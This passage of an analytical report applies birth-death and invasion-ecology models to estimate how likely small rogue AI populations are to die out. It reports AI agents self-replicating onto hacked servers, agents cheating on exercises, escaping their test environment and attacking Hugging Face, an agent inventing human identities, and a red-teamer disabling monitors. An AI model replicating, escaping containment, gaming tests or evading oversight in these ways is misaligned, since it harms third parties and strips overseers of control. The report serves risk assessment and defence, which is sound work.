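The population gains units at the rate b n and loses them at the constant rate C, so Dₙ/Bₙ is C/(b n). Write M for C/b. Then:

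- The second unit is worth M times as much as the first, the third M/2 times as much as the second, and the fourth M/3 times as much as the third.
- Compared with the first unit, the worths are therefore 1, M, M²/2!, M³/3! and so on, which add up to e^M.
- For the total to be one, the first unit must be worth e^(−M).

The (k + 1)th unit is then worth e^(−M) Mᵏ/k!. This is the chance that a Poisson variable with mean M equals k. (A Poisson variable counts events that happen independently at a steady average rate, such as the number of calls reaching a switchboard in an hour.) Adding up the worths of the first n units gives

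survival probability from n units = chance that a Poisson variable with mean M is below n

The table compares the two defences. In the last column, M is 10, so the defence removes units as fast as ten units can replace them.

| Starting units | Each unit found separately, R = 1.25 | Fixed total rate, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 67% | 3% |
| 10 | 89% | 46% |
| 15 | 96% | 92% |
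| 20 | 99% | 99.7% |

A lone unit has a reproduction number (R) of only 0.1 against a fixed-rate defence because the whole defence is directed at it. As the population grows, the same number of removals is spread over more units, so R rises to 0.5 with five units, 1 with ten and 2 with twenty.

This creates a threshold, a size below which a population tends to shrink and above which it tends to grow. Ecologists call the pattern a strong Allee effect. In a deterministic version of the model, nine units would always die out and eleven would always take over. With chance included, nine units survive 33% of the time and eleven survive 58% of the time. Larger thresholds are sharper. If M is 1,000 instead of 10, a population that starts 10% below the threshold survives about once in 1,600 attempts, and one that starts 10% above it dies out about once in 1,000. As with the lead in a battle, the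 outcome is in doubt only when the starting population is within roughly the square root of the threshold on either side of it.

There is no such threshold when the defence finds each unit separately. The first unit adds the most to the force's chances, 20 percentage points, and each later unit adds less. Against the fixed-rate defence, the first unit adds almost nothing, and the tenth and eleventh add the most, 12.5 points each.

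Extra effort also affects the two defences differently. Doubling the removal rate in the middle column of the table cuts R to 0.625, so a population of any size is certain to die out. A fixed-rate defence is very effective early on but of little use late. Doubling its rate moves the threshold from 10 to 20, which cuts the survival chance of 15 units from 92% to about 10%, but a population that has already reached 50 is still almost certain to survive.

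Both cases are extremes. A defence may be unable to use its full capacity against a lone unit because the unit is hard to find. Suppose the removal rate rises with the number of units but levels off, reaching half its maximum at five units, while the threshold remains ten. By this report's calculation, a lone unit then survives about 0.2% of the time, roughly forty times as often as against a defence that can always find a target. From ten units, the chance of survival is still about 46%. The defence's ability to find scarce targets therefore greatly affects the survival of the smallest populations but has little effect on those near the threshold.

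### Why the start decides most of the outcome

If R stays at 1.25, a population that has grown to 20 units has a 1% chance of ever dying out, so almost all of the risk of extinction comes before it reaches that size.

*Bayesian inference for a partially observed birth-death process using data on proportions* (2018) gives the extinction probability by any time t when the defence finds each unit separately. For n starting units it is

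[d (1 − e^(−(b − d)t)) / (b − d e^(−(b − d)t))]ⁿ

The average wait before one unit sets up another is 1/b. When R is 1.25, a lone unit's family has an 80% chance of eventually dying out. That chance is 42% within a time of 1/b, 72% within 5/b and 78% within 10/b. So more than half of all extinctions happen within the average wait, and about nine in ten happen within five times that wait.

Families that survive this period look as if they were certain to. The average size of all families, including the extinct ones, grows like e^((b − d)t) and is about 2.7 units at time five. Only 28% of families still exist by then, and these average 9.6 units, by this report's calculation from the formulas that Novozhilov and colleagues give. Someone who saw only the survivors would conclude that the population grows more than twice as fast as it does.

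The bias is greatest at the start. A lone unit whose family lasts must have set up a second unit before the defence found it. The first event of either kind comes at the combined rate b + d, so the wait for that second unit averages 0.56 units of time instead of one. Against the fixed-rate defence with a threshold of ten, the wait averages 0.09, because the defence removed all the slower starters. A lone founder that succeeded against such a defence would appear to have multiplied eleven times as fast as normal, although it had no special ability. The bias shrinks as the family grows. By this report's calculation, with R at 1.25, families that will last grow about twice as fast as the true rate while they have five units, and 24% faster while they have ten.

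"Survival" in these formulas means growing without limit, which no real population does. Bansaye and Méléard show that if competition between the units makes the death rate rise with crowding, extinction is certain eventually, though it can take a long time. If R is 1.25 and there is room for only 50 units, a population that has filled the space lasts for nearly 40,000 units of time on average, by this report's calculation.

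Gusset, Müller and Grimm (2012), in *Establishment probability in newly founded populations*, separately measure the chance that a new population reaches an established phase, in which its numbers fluctuate in a characteristic way, and the much steadier risk that it dies out in each short period after that. The number of founders affects the chance of establishment but has little effect on the later risk of extinction.

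### When both sides reproduce and kill

So far only the small force has multiplied, and the defence has stayed the same size. Biologists who engineer bacteria have a reason to study the case where both sides grow, because they would like a mixture of two strains to end up containing only the one that was more common at the start. That would turn a small difference into a clear signal.

Függer, Nowak and Rybicki (2024), in *Majority consensus thresholds in competitive Lotka–Volterra populations*, asked how large a lead this takes. The Lotka–Volterra model is a standard description of competing species. In their random version, each individual reproduces and dies at fixed rates, and individuals also kill in random encounters. Members of the two species meet at a rate proportional to the product of their numbers, as with hits in Lanchester's area fire. Unless they state otherwise, the two species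 have identical rates, so the only advantage either can have is in numbers.

The table gives the lead that the larger species needs to win with probability at least 1 − 1/n, where n is the total number of individuals at the start. The results give each lead only up to a constant factor. The last row comes from earlier work that Függer and colleagues cite.

| Who dies when two individuals fight | Lead needed for a nearly certain win |
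|---|---|
| Both rivals | Between √(log n) and (log n)² |
| One of the two rivals | Between √n and √(n log n) |
| Rivals and members of the same species, at matching rates | Almost the whole population |
| Only members of the same species | No lead is enough |
| Nobody | Almost the whole population |

When a fight kills both rivals, the gap between the two populations stays the same, so without births or other deaths, a lead of one would always be enough to win. Chance affects the outcome only through those births and deaths, which are rare compared with fights while both populations are large. When a fight kills only one rival, each side is equally likely to lose a member, so the gap grows or shrinks at random.

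The difference becomes large in big populations. If we ignore the formulas' unknown constants and use base-two logarithms, √n is 1,000 and (log n)² is about 400 for a million individuals. For a trillion individuals, √n is a million and (log n)² is about 1,600. The best figure previously proven for fights that kill both sides was of the order of √(n log n), in a model without natural deaths.

For a small force, the second row is the most useful comparison. A lead of around √n also decides a battle under the linear law, where neither side reproduces. So reproduction doesn't rescue the smaller side when both multiply at the same rate. A small force benefits when it grows faster than its enemy.

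In the third row, by contrast, individuals are in as much danger from their own kind as from the enemy. Belonging to the larger side is therefore no protection, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the starting population. A side with 200 out of 500, or 200 million out of 500 million, would win 40% of the time. In the square-law battle, 200 have practically no chance against 300.

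Függer and colleagues note that their model leaves out much of real microbial life, including physical space and the internal state of each cell. Without random events, the model would be deterministic, and the species that starts ahead would always win, provided that it suffers more from its rival than from its own crowding.

### How many founders does a new population need?

People have released many small groups of animals and plants into new places, by accident or on purpose, and have often recorded how many individuals they released and whether the population lasted. These records are a good test of the theory, although the newcomers do not face a defending force that is trying to destroy them.

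According to *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, most introduced populations die out within a few generations. About 10% of invasive weeds become established, compared with about 30% of introductions in conservation programmes and in biological control, where people release an insect to attack a pest.

A population is more likely to establish itself if it starts with more founders. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 56 studies and found a positive effect on average in every group of data they examined, though weaker for plants than for animals. In the 11 studies that were experiments with usable raw data, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose about elevenfold for every tenfold increase in founders. The number of founders mattered most between 10 and 100.

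If each founder has its own independent chance, ten times as many founders should raise the odds at least tenfold, and by more once success is common. Against a fixed-rate defence with a threshold of ten, going from one founder to ten raises the odds nearly 19,000-fold, by this report's calculation. The elevenfold rise in the experiments is far closer to the prediction for independent chances and, if anything, falls below it.

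In 2019 Moulton and Cropper reported that the number of founders had no effect on establishment in a large collection of bird introductions. *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, a re-analysis of the same data, found a strong effect. According to the re-analysis, one of Moulton and Cropper's analyses used only 27% of the data, covering releases of 2 to 10 birds, and success was consistently low across that range.

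The re-analysis also found that success follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of founder numbers. Founders with independent chances of success would produce the same shape, so the curve alone doesn't show a threshold. A threshold is visible only if the curve is still S-shaped on an ordinary scale, or if ten founders succeed much more than ten times as often as one.

### Good sites and bad sites

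Memmott, Craze and colleagues (2005) ran one of the cleanest experiments, reported in *The effect of propagule size on the invasion of an alien insect*. They released a psyllid, a small sap-sucking insect that attacks a weed, at 55 places along a 135-kilometre line in New Zealand, with 2 to 270 founders at each. One release actually contained a single insect, which still established a population, presumably because it was a female that had already mated.

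The table compares the results after five years with two models that this report fitted roughly by eye. In the first model, every founder at every site has a 3% chance of starting a lasting family. In the second, that chance is 20% at half of the sites and 1% at the other half.

| Planned founders | Releases that established | Same chance everywhere | Good and bad sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 10 | 6% | 19% |
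| 4 | 3 of 10 | 11% | 31% |
| 10 | 4 of 10 | 26% | 49% |
| 30 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 63% |
| 90 | 8 of 10 | 94% | 80% |
| 270 | 5 of 5 | almost 100% | 97% |

Each row covers too few releases to prove much on its own, but small releases did better than the first model predicts and large ones did worse. The second model's predictions are close to the results at every size. Success depends on the quality of the site, so a few founders are enough at a good site and even ninety may fail at a bad one.

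Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying invasion risk*, worked out the mathematics of this effect. Differences between sites flatten the curve of success against group size, because they lower the success rate of large groups far more than that of small ones. Duncan and colleagues expect this flattening in most real data and conclude that an unfavourable environment is often the main reason an introduction fails. Site quality is like shared luck in a battle, because it affects all the founders at a site and adding more does not average it out.

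Australia's dung beetles show both patterns. Between 1969 and 1984, the national science agency released African beetles across the country to break down cattle dung. *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success* (Duncan, 2016) analyses 391 of these releases, covering two species.

The first species, *Onthophagus gazella*, established in 223 of 293 places. The number of founders, which ranged from 53 to 7,380, made almost no difference. Establishment depended almost entirely on climate. All 37 releases failed where the wettest quarter of the year averaged below 15°C, and all 172 succeeded where it averaged above 25°C.

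The second species, *Onitis alexis*, established in 46 of 98 places. Its sites were all rather poor, but none were hopeless. Larger releases did better, as they would if only individual luck mattered. Duncan estimated that each beetle had about a 0.2% chance of founding a lasting line. By this report's calculation, 60 beetles would succeed about 11% of the time, 365 about half the time and 2,000 about 98% of the time. In the simplest birth-death model, a 0.2% chance corresponds to an R of only 1.002. Still, the number of founders alone was a poor predictor of which releases would succeed.

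A laboratory experiment on flies, *Propagule pressure helps overcome adverse environmental conditions during population establishment*, found the same interaction. The number of founders hardly mattered at the best temperatures, but larger groups did better in harsh conditions, especially in the cold. The formula (1/R)ⁿ explains why. If R is 5, a group of two founders survives 96% of the time, so adding more makes little difference. If R is 1.05, a group of two survives 9% of the time and a group of fifty survives 91%.

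Whether the founders arrive together or in batches can also matter. Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, found that colonisation of an unfamiliar environment depended on the number of separate introductions and not on the size of each. But in the fly experiment, adding the flies in batches helped in the cold and hurt in the heat. Splitting a group makes no difference when every founder has a fixed, independent chance of success. Splitting helps if a bad spell would otherwise hit all the founders at once, and hurts if each batch is too small to survive alone.

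### How common are population thresholds?

Thresholds in nature usually have causes other than a fixed-rate defence. Scattered animals may fail to find mates, for example, or a small group may be unable to drive off predators. Whatever the cause, individuals do worse when there are fewer of them, which is called an Allee effect. If the effect is strong enough, R falls below one in small populations, which creates a threshold.

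One way to include this is to change the formula for independent chances. *Translating macroecological models to predict microbial establishment probability*, which deals with microbes that farmers add to their fields, uses

establishment probability = 1 − q^(Nᶜ)

where N is the number of founders and q is the chance that a lone one fails. If c is one, the founders are independent. If c is greater than one, each founder benefits from the presence of the others. Suppose a lone founder succeeds 1% of the time. Ten founders then succeed about 10% of the time if c is one and 63% of the time if c is two.

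Thresholds are hard to detect in field data. An Allee effect makes the curve steeper and differences between sites make it flatter, so a threshold could exist even where the curve is gentle. Duncan warns that the models used for the dung beetles could detect an Allee effect only if sites differed little. Duncan also warns that the data for these two species included no releases of fewer than 50 beetles, the sizes at which an effect would be strongest. The success of a single psyllid in New Zealand shows that in some species one individual can found a population, at least if it has already mated.

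Musgrave, Girard and Lutscher (2015) describe invasive forest insects that have to pass a threshold before they can establish, and research into using that threshold to control them. If such a threshold exists, a control programme doesn't have to kill every insect, because a population pushed far enough below it will probably die out on its own.

Without a threshold, any survivors can rebuild the population. If R is 1.25 and a programme removes all but five units from a population of thousands, then returns to its usual effort, the population recovers 67% of the time. To prevent invasions, Cassey and colleagues recommend cutting releases to single figures or zero, and add that only complete exclusion guarantees that a species will not become established.

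## How likely is a small rogue AI population to be wiped out?

If each rogue AI system sets up an average of two more before someone removes it, and removals are independent, a population that starts with one system dies out half the time, and one that starts with ten dies out about 0.1% of the time. If each system sets up fewer than one more on average, extinction is certain. Nobody knows whether real systems would average more or fewer than one. Researchers have measured how often AI models can set up a working copy on an easy target, but estimates of how quickly defenders would find and remove the copies are still largely guesswork.

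### What would have to be measured

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced a scenario called rogue replication. As Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. (An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task with little supervision.)

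Company safety policies have since given replication less weight, while models have become much better at it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release.

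To calculate the extinction probability of a rogue AI population, we would need to know what fraction of attempts to set up a new unit succeed and how many attempts a unit makes before it is removed. If each success adds one unit, the reproduction number R is the product of these two numbers. We would also need to know whether removal gets easier or harder as the population grows, because that determines whether a population threshold exists.

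Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, define a unit as an active AI system that can help add more units. A break-in or a stolen copy of a model therefore doesn't count until it leads to another working system. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one. A population can grow by copying a model onto hacked computers, by using stolen access keys to run a company's model, or by recruiting AI systems that are already running. It loses units when they use up their computing budget, lose access or get shut down.

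### How often can a model set up a working copy?

Earlier tests covered only parts of the process. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which an AI model copied itself 70% of the time, but the researchers had given it access to the target computer. Another project, RepliBench, tested the necessary skills one at a time.

Air and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit Palisade Research, published the first test of the whole sequence in May 2026. The agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The Qwen models in the table are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters (weights). The Claude and GPT models are proprietary and had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

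| Model making the attempt | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 (2025) | 0 of 132 | 0% |
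| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its success rate falls from 19% to 7% if refusals count as failures. The more relevant figure depends on how the population began. Someone who released a replicating system on purpose could choose instructions it accepts, while a system that escaped by accident might refuse to copy itself or never try.

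The servers were easy targets, each with a single, low-difficulty weakness and no defences. The researchers also supplied the expensive graphics chips that large models need, which most computers on the internet lack. A rogue unit in the real world would first have to find suitable machines, and many of its attempts would fail at that stage. But Claude's success rate on this task rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and companies have released stronger models since. The measured rate is therefore too high for real-world conditions but too low for current models, and both errors are hard to estimate.

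Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They set up four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model copied itself to the second machine, that copy made another on the third, and the third machine's copy made one on the fourth, without human help. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

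The copies formed a chain rather than a growing population, because each had only one new target. If every unit gets one attempt, R can't exceed one, and at a 33% success rate it is 0.33. Three successes in a row would then happen about once in 27 tries. Growth requires units that keep trying after both failures and successes.

### From success rates to a reproduction number

At a 33% success rate, a unit needs to average more than three attempts before removal for R to exceed one. At 6%, the lowest rate among the open-weight models that succeeded at all, it needs about 17. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate was this low in tests where the new copy also had to start attacking the next target by itself. The table was calculated for this report. Its last column assumes that every attempt takes 54 minutes, the average for the three steps of the chain, though failed attempts may well be shorter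 or longer.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for R = 1 | Attempts needed for R = 2 | Time needed for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 | 33 | 15 hours |
| 19% | 5.2 | 10.4 | 4.7 hours |
| 33% | 3 | 6 | 2.7 hours |
| 81% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 hours |

If targets were as plentiful and as easy as those in the experiment, defenders would have to remove the average unit within a few hours to keep the better models from spreading. Defenders would have days or weeks if only one machine in a hundred were that easy a target and a unit had to try them all blindly. The 6% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only two successes in 32 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 20%, or an average of 58 attempts per success down to five.

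The number of attempts also varies from unit to unit, and this variation changes the extinction probability even when R stays the same. The previous section's formula, which gives a lone founder's family a 1/R probability of dying out, assumes that defenders remove units at random at a steady rate. The next table, also calculated for this report, compares that case with two others, with R equal to 2 in every row.

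| How defenders remove units | One founder dies out | All of ten founders die out |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit gets exactly six attempts, each with a one-in-three chance | 13% | about 1 in a billion |
| Steady random removal | 50% | 0.1% |
| Nine units in ten fall before their first attempt, and the rest average 20 successes | 95% | 60% |

Defences on the internet probably resemble the last row more than the first, because a well-run company may notice an intruder within minutes while a forgotten server can stay compromised for months. If so, most small rogue populations would die out quickly even with an R well above one, and the few survivors would be those that happened to land on neglected machines.

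Copies may also be weaker than the system that made them. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, but it installed a Qwen model that succeeded only 19% of the time. If every unit makes four attempts on average, the founder sets up an average of 3.2 units, but each of those sets up only about 0.8, so the population is certain to die out eventually, however skilled the founder is. A proprietary model could avoid this by obtaining its own weights, or by running more instances of itself through stolen access keys.

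### A threshold created by teamwork

So far, each unit has worked alone. Crawley and Tanaka ask what happens if units work together, so that a larger population is better at acquiring computers.

Their starting point is a population of N independent units. In each interval of length τ, every unit makes one attempt, which succeeds with probability q and adds κ units on average. Over the same interval the population loses a fraction μ of its units. The expected population therefore changes at the rate

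τ dN/dt = N (κ q − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is less. Gains and losses are both proportional to the population's size, N, so size doesn't affect whether it grows. In this report's terms, R is κq/μ.

If the units collaborate, they make one joint attempt per interval, with a success probability p(N) that depends on how many of them there are:

τ dN/dt = N [κ p(N) − μ]

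To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. Each extra step of depth multiplies the number of paths to explore, so the work grows exponentially with depth. They assume that each extra step rescues a constant share of the attempts that would otherwise fail, and that N units can do N times the useful work of one. If a group of size N₀ has succeeded with probability p₀ in tests, a group of size N succeeds with probability

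p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

The parameter β, the collaboration gain, measures how much larger groups benefit. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ. Solving for N gives the threshold:

N_crit = N₀ [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In one illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to break even, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the population then cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4%, so reducing that chance from 90% to 80% takes nearly five doublings, or about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would therefore expect the population to shrink, even though a population of 500 of the same agents would be expected to grow.

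That figure is very sensitive to β, because β is an exponent. By this report's calculation, halving β raises the threshold to about 13,400 agents, and doubling it lowers the threshold to 86. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β from the published scores of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Their estimates ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. In the example, this range would put the threshold from about 1,800 agents down to 88. Each estimate rests on three data points, for 1, 4 and 16 agents, and the test did not involve setting up new units.

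The way units share work also matters. Crawley and Tanaka tried several alternatives with the other numbers unchanged:

- If coordination wastes effort, so that useful work grows more slowly than the population, the threshold rises to about 1,714.
- If useful work levels off because of a bottleneck such as a shared message channel, it is about 550.
- If crowding eventually makes a group less effective, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow, and larger ones shrink back.

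Small improvements in defence have a large effect in this model. If defenders removed a quarter more units in each interval, the break-even success rate would rise from 20% to 25% and the threshold from 463 to about 2,900, by this report's calculation. If they removed a quarter fewer, the threshold would fall to about 82.

Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy model and do not know whether any current group of agents is near a threshold. They point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16. They recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually, measuring how the agents' abilities grow as the number rises.

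### Putting chance into the threshold

Crawley and Tanaka's equations describe the expected population, so they don't give an extinction probability. One way to calculate it is to turn the model into a birth-death process, in which units are added or lost one at a time. By this report's calculation, using the main example's numbers, a population that starts with 400 units becomes established about 12% of the time, compared with about half the time for 463 units and 92% for 550. A population starting with 100 units would become established less than once in a trillion attempts.

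The odds are this poor because R rises so slowly with the number of units. It is 0.5 for 16 units, 0.78 for 100 and only 1.11 for 1,000. A group of 100 would have to get lucky hundreds of times to reach the size at which R is one.

However, adding units one at a time doesn't fit the collaborative version very well, because a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone. Suppose that a success adds as many units as the population already has, and that defenders remove 20% of the units in each interval. At the threshold of 463, one attempt in five succeeds. A success multiplies the population by 1.8, and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. The average of the two multipliers, weighted by their probabilities, is one, so the expected population stays level.

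A typical population would still shrink. Ten intervals with the usual two successes multiply it by 1.8² × 0.8⁸, which is about 0.54. The expected size stays level only because a few very lucky populations become enormous. For a typical population to stay the same size, the success rate has to reach 27.5%, which takes about 7,800 units instead of 463. If each success added a tenth as many units and removals were also a tenth as frequent, it would take about 615 units. The threshold for a population that usually survives can therefore be far higher than the published formula's, and it depends on whether growth comes in a few big jumps or many small steps.

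### What computer worms suggest

Computer worms, which have copied themselves across networks for decades, show how R can be kept below one. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Each infected machine tried random internet addresses to find others with the same flaw.

About 360,000 of the 4.3 billion such addresses belong to vulnerable computers, so one random address in 11,930 leads to a new infection. R is therefore the number of addresses that an infected machine tries before someone disconnects it, divided by 11,930. Sarah Sellke, Ness Shroff and Saurabh Bagchi used this reasoning in the 2000s to model worms as a branching process, in which every infected machine independently produces a random number of new infections. They proposed limiting how many different addresses a computer can contact. With a limit of 10,000, R is 0.84, so the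 outbreak is certain to die out, after an average of about six infections for each machine infected at the start.

The limit works even if nobody has identified the worm, and it rarely affects ordinary users because they seldom contact thousands of new addresses. It would be much less effective against an AI agent that looks for a suitable target before attacking. If 33% of attempts succeeded, defenders would have to stop the average unit by its third serious attempt, and if 81% succeeded, they would have to stop it by its first.

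Worms also depend on a fixed set of flaws, so they run out of targets as people repair their machines. By contrast, Air and colleagues' agents found a different type of weakness at each step of the chain. But rogue AI systems are harder to copy and run than worms. Code Red was a few kilobytes and could run on an ordinary server, while even the smaller Qwen models take up tens of gigabytes and need special hardware. Copying that much data takes time, and both the copying and the electricity and computing bills can attract attention.

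### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed independent account of the numbers.

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but one started a message board on a shared system, and more than 50 joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat on the exercises. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the exercises were scored.

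The group recruited quickly. Of 533 agents on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. The board also preserved what earlier agents had learned, so new arrivals could take over projects from agents that had stopped running. One agent arrived about ten hours after the board began and went on to coordinate hundreds of others.

But the group depended on OpenAI for new members. Its numbers rose when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. They fell early on 12 July, when a large share of the runs, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, ended at about the same time. METR doesn't know why. Crawley and Tanaka would count recruitment as growth, but this kind of growth stops when there are no more recruits. The agents were not a rogue AI population in this report's sense, because OpenAI started all of them and they did not set up more of their kind.

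The incident is more informative about starting numbers. The extinction formulas matter most for groups of one, five or ten, and here about 700 agents were acting together within days. If 700 independent units had an R of even 1.1, individual bad luck would practically never wipe them out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI companies could have swarms hundreds of times larger if they automate their research (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He was describing authorised agents, but a rogue population might come from such groups.

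Crawley and Tanaka's threshold of 463 comes from an invented example, and nobody has measured how the agents' ability to acquire computers grew with their numbers. We therefore can't conclude that 700 or 1,200 agents had passed the threshold.

Two other incidents became public in 2026. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as another message board. During a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several human identities and tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Its use of the anonymity network Tor set off the institute's alarm. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported that the test involved agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models.

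No self-sustaining population of rogue AI systems is publicly known. In October 2026 Crawley and Tanaka wrote that no one had yet observed a population takeoff. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents often broke rules to complete hard tasks, but METR knew of no egregious actions by agents to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

### Were the agents rogue?

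Several commentators think "rogue" is the wrong word for what happened. Cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026) that the agent had cheated to do what it was asked (*The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). Techdirt calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that the word draws attention away from how OpenAI designed the tests and what its managers decided, and could help the company's defence.

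In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), who writes as a security engineer, blames the incident on a familiar design error. OpenAI was running agents trained to break into software. It put them in separate compartments but let all of them reach a shared component with network access. Engineers have known for decades that such compartments fail, so they normally add further barriers and monitoring.

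According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), other observers called the same events the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about, although the immediate harm was limited.

The Code Red worm spread without having any intentions, so intent matters less to the odds of survival than this argument might suggest. But both objections affect the estimate of R. If Horatau is right, the agents succeeded largely because one system was badly protected, so their success is a poor guide to how they would do against better defences. If Woodward is right, they had little reason to keep running after the test, let alone to set up successors, so R could be low even if they were able to copy themselves. A system that succeeds in 33% of its attempts to copy itself but almost never tries has an R close to zero.

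An agent that sets out to cheat may also end up trying to survive, because it can get more done on a long task if it has more computers and nobody interrupts it. The Hugging Face agents began by looking for a way to pass an exercise and ended up inside another company's servers, so a narrow goal doesn't reliably limit what a group of agents will do.

### How well would a rogue deployment withstand a shutdown?

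The best available evidence on removing rogue AIs comes from inside the AI companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether the agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps operating by itself without human knowledge or approval.

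METR concluded that AIs plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. In the progress report, METR adds that they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. In the terms used here, R might exceed one while nobody is looking for the deployment, but a determined company could push it below one.

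Companies might not start looking for rogue AIs in time. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Current models do much of their reasoning in similar readable notes, so METR judged that it would be very hard for them to do the same.

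These findings support only limited conclusions, because METR gave a judgement rather than a probability, and any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out. The report also concerns computers that the companies own and can switch off. A population spread over hacked machines around the world would face many separate defenders, some of whom would never notice it.

The assessment is also becoming outdated, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the months after March 2026. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined a single company's account of its own risks. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review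 relatively lightweight, so it does not replace a repeat of the larger exercise. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories quickly tightened containment after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up.

Late detection changes how to interpret the extinction formulas. Suppose R is 2 until the population reaches 100 units, when defenders notice it and cut R to 0.5. A lone founder has a 50% chance of reaching 100 units, but the population will then certainly die out if the defenders keep R at 0.5.

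The defenders would have to keep up the shutdown for longer than they might expect. By this report's calculation, the chance that all the units are gone reaches 50% only after between eight and nine average unit lifetimes. After five lifetimes, only about eight of the 100 units remain on average, and the shutdown might look like a success. If the defenders relaxed at that point and R returned to 2, the population would recover about 94% of the time.

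## What do shared failures and repeated escapes do to those odds?

Suppose defenders have an even chance of removing each of 100 copies of a rogue AI this month. If every removal is independent, they have practically no chance of removing all 100. But if there is also a 10% chance that somebody finds a countermeasure that works on every copy, the chance that all the copies are removed is at least 10%, whether there are 100 or a million.

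Copies of one model are far from independent because they have the same weights. A trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest, and a filter that recognises one can recognise them all. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) points out that companies test and monitor agents one at a time but deploy them as populations that share credentials, stored information and infrastructure. Cancelling one credential can therefore stop many agents at once. Hardware creates a similar weakness. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so a handful of companies could cut off a large part of a population that depended on those centres.

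Like the weather in a battle, these are forms of shared luck, and extra units give little protection against them.

### Doublings and sweeps

Mathematicians call a sudden mass removal a catastrophe. In a binomial catastrophe, each unit survives with the same fixed probability (Goncalves and Huillet, 2021, *A generating function approach to Markov chains undergoing binomial catastrophes*).

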